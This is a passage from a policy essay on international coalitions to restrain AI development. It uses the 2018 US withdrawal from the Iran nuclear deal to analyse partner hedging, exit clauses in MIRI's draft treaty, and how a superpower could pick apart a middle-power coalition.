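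Washington may try to forbid hedging. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperates on AI supply chains. China launched a rival AI organisation in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined both. The State Department has drafted a letter telling governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, though nobody has established whether Washington sent it. The wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers unconnected to China, so a rule meant to keep partners loyal could stop them from organising any protection of their own.

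### Recognising a hedge in a restraint coalition

A partner that wanted to hedge would probably keep voting with the coalition but do less than it promised. Each likely sign of this also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Stronger evidence of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips or models from both sides | Lower prices, or a backup in case one supplier cuts it off | Keeping the rival's systems in sensitive networks when a good substitute is available |
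| Slow enforcement of export controls | Too few inspectors, or weak laws | Prompt action against everyone except the rival's suppliers |
| Quiet assurances to the target | An attempt to prevent a mistaken attack | Hiding the assurances from partners, or promising what the treaty forbids |
| Joining the rival's AI organisation | Wanting a say in both sets of rules | Sharing the coalition's plans or blocking its penalties there |

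A single sign of hedging is weak evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of partners are hedging, and 80% of hedgers and 40% of loyal partners enforce the limits slowly. A slow partner is then 46% likely to be hedging. Suppose also that 60% of hedgers and 10% of loyal partners give the target secret assurances. A slow partner that has done so is 84% likely to be hedging, if the two signs are independent within each group.

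Even a secret assurance may not reveal what a partner wants. An American official who knew about the Saudi crown prince's assurance to Iran, but not about his reported advice to Trump to attack, could have thought he opposed the war.

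## How a coalition splits: the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal

The Gulf states hedged but stayed in their coalition. In May 2018, the United States left a coalition in which it was the strongest member, withdrawing from the nuclear deal that it, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union had made with Iran in 2015. The others stayed in the deal, and the United States then threatened their companies with penalties for trade that the deal allowed. This was worse for them than ordinary abandonment, in which a partner leaves but doesn't obstruct those who stay.

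### What the deal required

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations but far below the 90% or so needed for a bomb. It could keep the equivalent of 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium and run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz. Iran was within these limits in February 2018, according to the IAEA (2018), and still within them in May.

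The UK Foreign Office's *British Foreign Secretary's Statement on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) lists what Iran had given up, including 95% of its low-enriched uranium and the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, had grown from a few months to at least a year.

In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors checked its compliance, and the other participants could restore UN sanctions through snapback if Iran cheated. The United States supplied most of both the threat of sanctions and the reward of relief, because few large companies would trade with Iran if they risked losing their American customers and banks.

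### Why Washington left and the Europeans stayed

President Trump gave his reasons for leaving the deal in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018). Some of the limits would expire, after which Iran could legally come close to a bomb. The deal did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and Trump thought the inspectors had too little access to military sites. He also said that secret Iranian files, which Israel had just published, proved Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy. The files mostly concerned work before the end of 2003, which the IAEA had already described in 2015.

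The Europeans stayed partly because they feared a war. Shortly before the exit, President Macron told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that "there could be war" if Trump withdrew, according to VOA's *Macron Warns of Risk of War if Trump Withdraws from Iran Deal* (2018). The day after the exit, in an interview published as DW's *Macron for broader deal with Iran* (2018), he argued that Europe's decision to stay would keep Iran from immediately restarting its nuclear work and would limit escalation. He also thought Europe had to defend the system of international agreements. *Joint statement from Chancellor Merkel, Prime Minister May and President Macron* (2018) pointed out that the UN Security Council had unanimously endorsed the deal.

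The allies disagreed less about Iran than the American exit suggests. Macron accepted that the deal needed additions on missiles, regional conflicts and the years after 2025. Britain, France and Germany had spent months looking for a way to meet Trump's concerns without reopening the text. The Europeans wanted to keep the existing limits while they negotiated better ones. Trump expected renewed sanctions to force Iran to accept a better deal.

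### What the European counter-measures achieved

The EU's first defence was the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation. It forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, lets them sue for damages those sanctions cause, and stops foreign court judgments based on them from taking effect in Europe (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). The EU extended it to the renewed American sanctions on 7 August 2018, the day the first of them took effect.

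The statute didn't keep companies in Iran. Total, Airbus, Siemens, Daimler and Maersk were among those that left or stopped taking new business. *European performance*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, puts the lost deals and profits at €38 billion or more, most of it French. Many of these companies had American subsidiaries that Washington could punish directly. The statute also let companies leave Iran for economic reasons, as Steptoe's *Cos. Caught Between Iran Sanctions and EU Blocking Statute* points out, and a company afraid of American penalties could usually find one. The law put pressure on European companies over a problem they hadn't caused and couldn't solve.

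In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a payment channel that was meant to match trades so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. A European buyer of Iranian goods would pay a European company that was selling to Iran, and INSTEX's Iranian counterpart would arrange the same kind of payment between Iranian importers and exporters. This could work only if Iran sold something to Europe. Its main export was oil, which Europe stopped buying in May 2019, when the Trump administration cancelled its sanctions waivers. By then, the founders had limited INSTEX to humanitarian goods.

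INSTEX completed one transaction, the sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medicine in March 2020, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. That was roughly one part in 76,000 of the business that Clingendael estimates Europe had lost. INSTEX's ten shareholder governments decided to close it in March 2023. The German Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking further transactions for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman blamed a lack of European will, according to Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*. Both accounts may be partly right, since Europe had never offered Iran much more than small sales of medicine, and Iran had little reason to help Europe present those as the sanctions relief it had been promised.

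Diplomacy achieved more, at least for a while. On the day the United States left, President Rouhani said Iran would stay in the deal but would enrich more uranium if talks with the other members failed, Reuters reported. Iran then kept to the main limits for a year. European promises probably helped, though Iran also wanted to keep Russian and Chinese support at the UN.

The remaining members later became divided. China kept buying some Iranian oil, and both China and Russia treated Iran's breaches as a natural result of the American exit. The Europeans condemned the breaches and started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Talks on bringing both the United States and Iran back into compliance began in Vienna in 2021 and failed. After Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in 2025, the EU restored its own sanctions, which left little European trade with Iran for the blocking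 statute to protect.

### Iran's programme after the exit

On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran said it would stop observing some of the deal's limits. In January 2020, it announced that it no longer accepted any restrictions on its nuclear operations, according to the IAEA (2021). The figures below come mainly from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) *Timeline*, a record of inspectors' reports. Those for May 2021 are from Murphy (2021), *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites*, and those for June 2025 are from paNOW (2025).

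| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium in stock |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 3.67% | Within the limit of 202.8 kg |
| August 2019 | 4.5% | Above the limit |
| November 2020 | 4.5% | 2,443 kg |
| May 2021 | 60% | 3,241 kg, of which 2.4 kg at 60% |
| May 2024 | 60% | 6,201 kg, of which 142 kg at 60% |
| 13 June 2025 | 60% | 9,875 kg, of which 441 kg at 60% |

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium eventually reached nearly 49 times what the deal allowed. Its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, fell to three or four months by September 2020, and by mid-2022 some experts put it at ten days or less. Iran also ended inspectors' right to short-notice visits in February 2021 and removed 27 of their cameras in June 2022, after the IAEA's board had criticised it.

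### Did the exit wreck a working restraint?

Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the deal, and the limits held until the reward for keeping them had mostly disappeared. Iran did exceed its limit on heavy water twice before the American exit, but only slightly, and it corrected this.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Ending United States Participation* (2018) makes the opposing case that the deal had at best delayed Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons while making its government richer. John Bolton, then national security adviser, wrote that the deal's record had already discredited it. Later inspections gave the critics some support. In 2019, the IAEA found traces of uranium at a site Iran had never declared, and Iran failed to explain these and similar traces elsewhere. But the traces seem to date from the early 2000s, so they are better evidence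 that Iran had hidden past nuclear work than that it was cheating on the deal.

Supporters of the exit could also point out that about three quarters of the growth in Iran's stock came after November 2020, mostly under a president who wanted to return to the deal. Other events, such as the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, also pushed Iran to build up its stock. Still, the United States stayed outside the deal and kept its sanctions in place throughout.

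The exit looks like a mistake even by the standard of the deal's critics. They feared Iran would be very close to a bomb once the limits expired, and Iran reached that point about three years before the first important limits were due to expire. This doesn't prove the deal would have worked permanently, because nobody knows what Iran would have done after 2025 or whether the allies could have agreed on anything to replace it.

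### What one member's exit changes

The target's incentives change first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran valued full sanctions relief at 100 and the burden of obeying the limits at 40, and that 80 of the relief depended on companies that feared American penalties. Before the exit, compliance gained Iran 60. Afterwards, it brought only 20 in relief for the same burden of 40. Iran might still comply while it waited if it saw a chance r that the Europeans or a new American president would restore the missing 80. Waiting is worthwhile if 20 + 80r is more than 40, so r has to be above 0.25. Iran's behaviour fits this fairly well, since it complied for a year and began breaking the limits around the time the oil waivers ended.

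The American exit also increased the burden on the remaining members, who had to replace what the United States had contributed while coping with American penalties. Even China's trade with Iran was 30% to 40% lower in mid-2019 than a year earlier, according to Clingendael.

The effect on later promises is harder to judge. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, warned beforehand that leaving would mark the United States as an unreliable partner, according to Israel Hayom's *French President Macron says there is no plan B for Iran deal* (2018). Trump claimed that the exit showed "the United States no longer makes empty threats." Both could be right, because a threat and an assurance are different promises. After the exit, Iran had more reason to believe that Washington would punish it, but less reason to believe that complying would end the punishment. In later talks, Iran asked for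 a guarantee that no future president would leave again, which President Biden could not give.

A coalition that orders a rival to shut down a training run would need the rival to believe that it will be punished if it continues and left alone if it stops. If the rival expects a strike or an embargo whatever it does, it has little reason to stop.

### Leaving MIRI's coalition

MIRI's draft treaty tries to keep the remaining countries safe when one leaves. MIRI presents orderly withdrawal as one of the agreement's alternatives to war. Under Article XV, a government may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

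During those 12 months, the departing country must help the others certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, Article XII would still allow attacks on it if it started work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for disarming a country on its way out. They want high barriers to leaving because one country's departure could lead others to follow it into a race.

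Trump signed the order to leave the Iran deal minutes after announcing the decision. A small country might comply with Article XV if it left the AI agreement, but the United States would have to surrender or destroy most of the world's AI chips to leave, and a government willing to do that would have little reason to go. A government that wanted to race would more likely ignore the clause and keep its chips.

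China would then be the only other founding member of the Council, and its only remaining remedy might be to attack a nuclear-armed country. America's allies would be worse off than the Europeans were in 2018, because the government they were supposed to restrain would also be protecting them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States.

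They mention stronger barriers that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chip clusters, or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Few governments would want to be the host that has to confiscate a superpower's computers.

### Pressing members one at a time

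The coalition of middle powers would have no superpower to lose at first, but an outside superpower could break it up by making it attractive for one member after another to leave early. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* relies on members sharing any retaliation. When a critic objected that a superpower could divide the members in this way, the plan's designers accepted that their first version had not addressed the problem. They thought the coalition would need heavy penalties for defectors and governments that believed deeply in the danger of superintelligence, since shallower motives could be easy to undermine.

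Penalties weaken with each departure, because fewer members are left to impose them. Suppose a coalition has 20 members, and each would do one unit of harm to any member that left (again, invented numbers). The first to leave would lose 19 units, so a superpower that threatens it with 15 can't make it leave. But if five members leave anyway, perhaps after elections, the next would lose only 14. A threat of 15 would then work, and the superpower could use it on one country after another.

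The Iran case also suggests that a superpower may be able to undermine a coalition without getting any government to defect. No European government left the deal in 2018, but European companies left Iran, and that was enough to undermine the deal. A middle power might vote for every penalty while its chip-equipment makers and banks quietly obeyed Washington. Fining these companies would repeat the mistake of the blocking statute. Paying them for lost American business might work better, though it would be expensive.

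### Whether a partial coalition can still work

MIRI argues that its agreement could survive without some countries because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips use. A country outside the agreement that was cut off from this supply chain would be left with chips that wear out and become obsolete. Members could offer it supervised computing time if it joined and ban imports of its AI services if it didn't.

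MIRI admits that members would still have to spend money monitoring countries outside the coalition, that researchers could move to those countries, and that member governments could secretly send forbidden work there. Better algorithms developed outside the coalition could also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, although MIRI expects this would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage.

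The argument is fairly convincing for a coalition that has lost Brazil or even Britain. It is much weaker for one that has lost the United States or China, because MIRI assumes that both belong. *The Closing Window* also imagines both as members, each bringing in its allies. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it couldn't get its closest European allies to leave too, but it could make their staying nearly worthless to Iran. If the United States left an AI coalition, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply it with new chips if they were willing to defy their protector, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. MIRI accepts that other countries might abandon the agreement and join the race if they had their own chips and doubted that anyone could stop an AI project outside the agreement.
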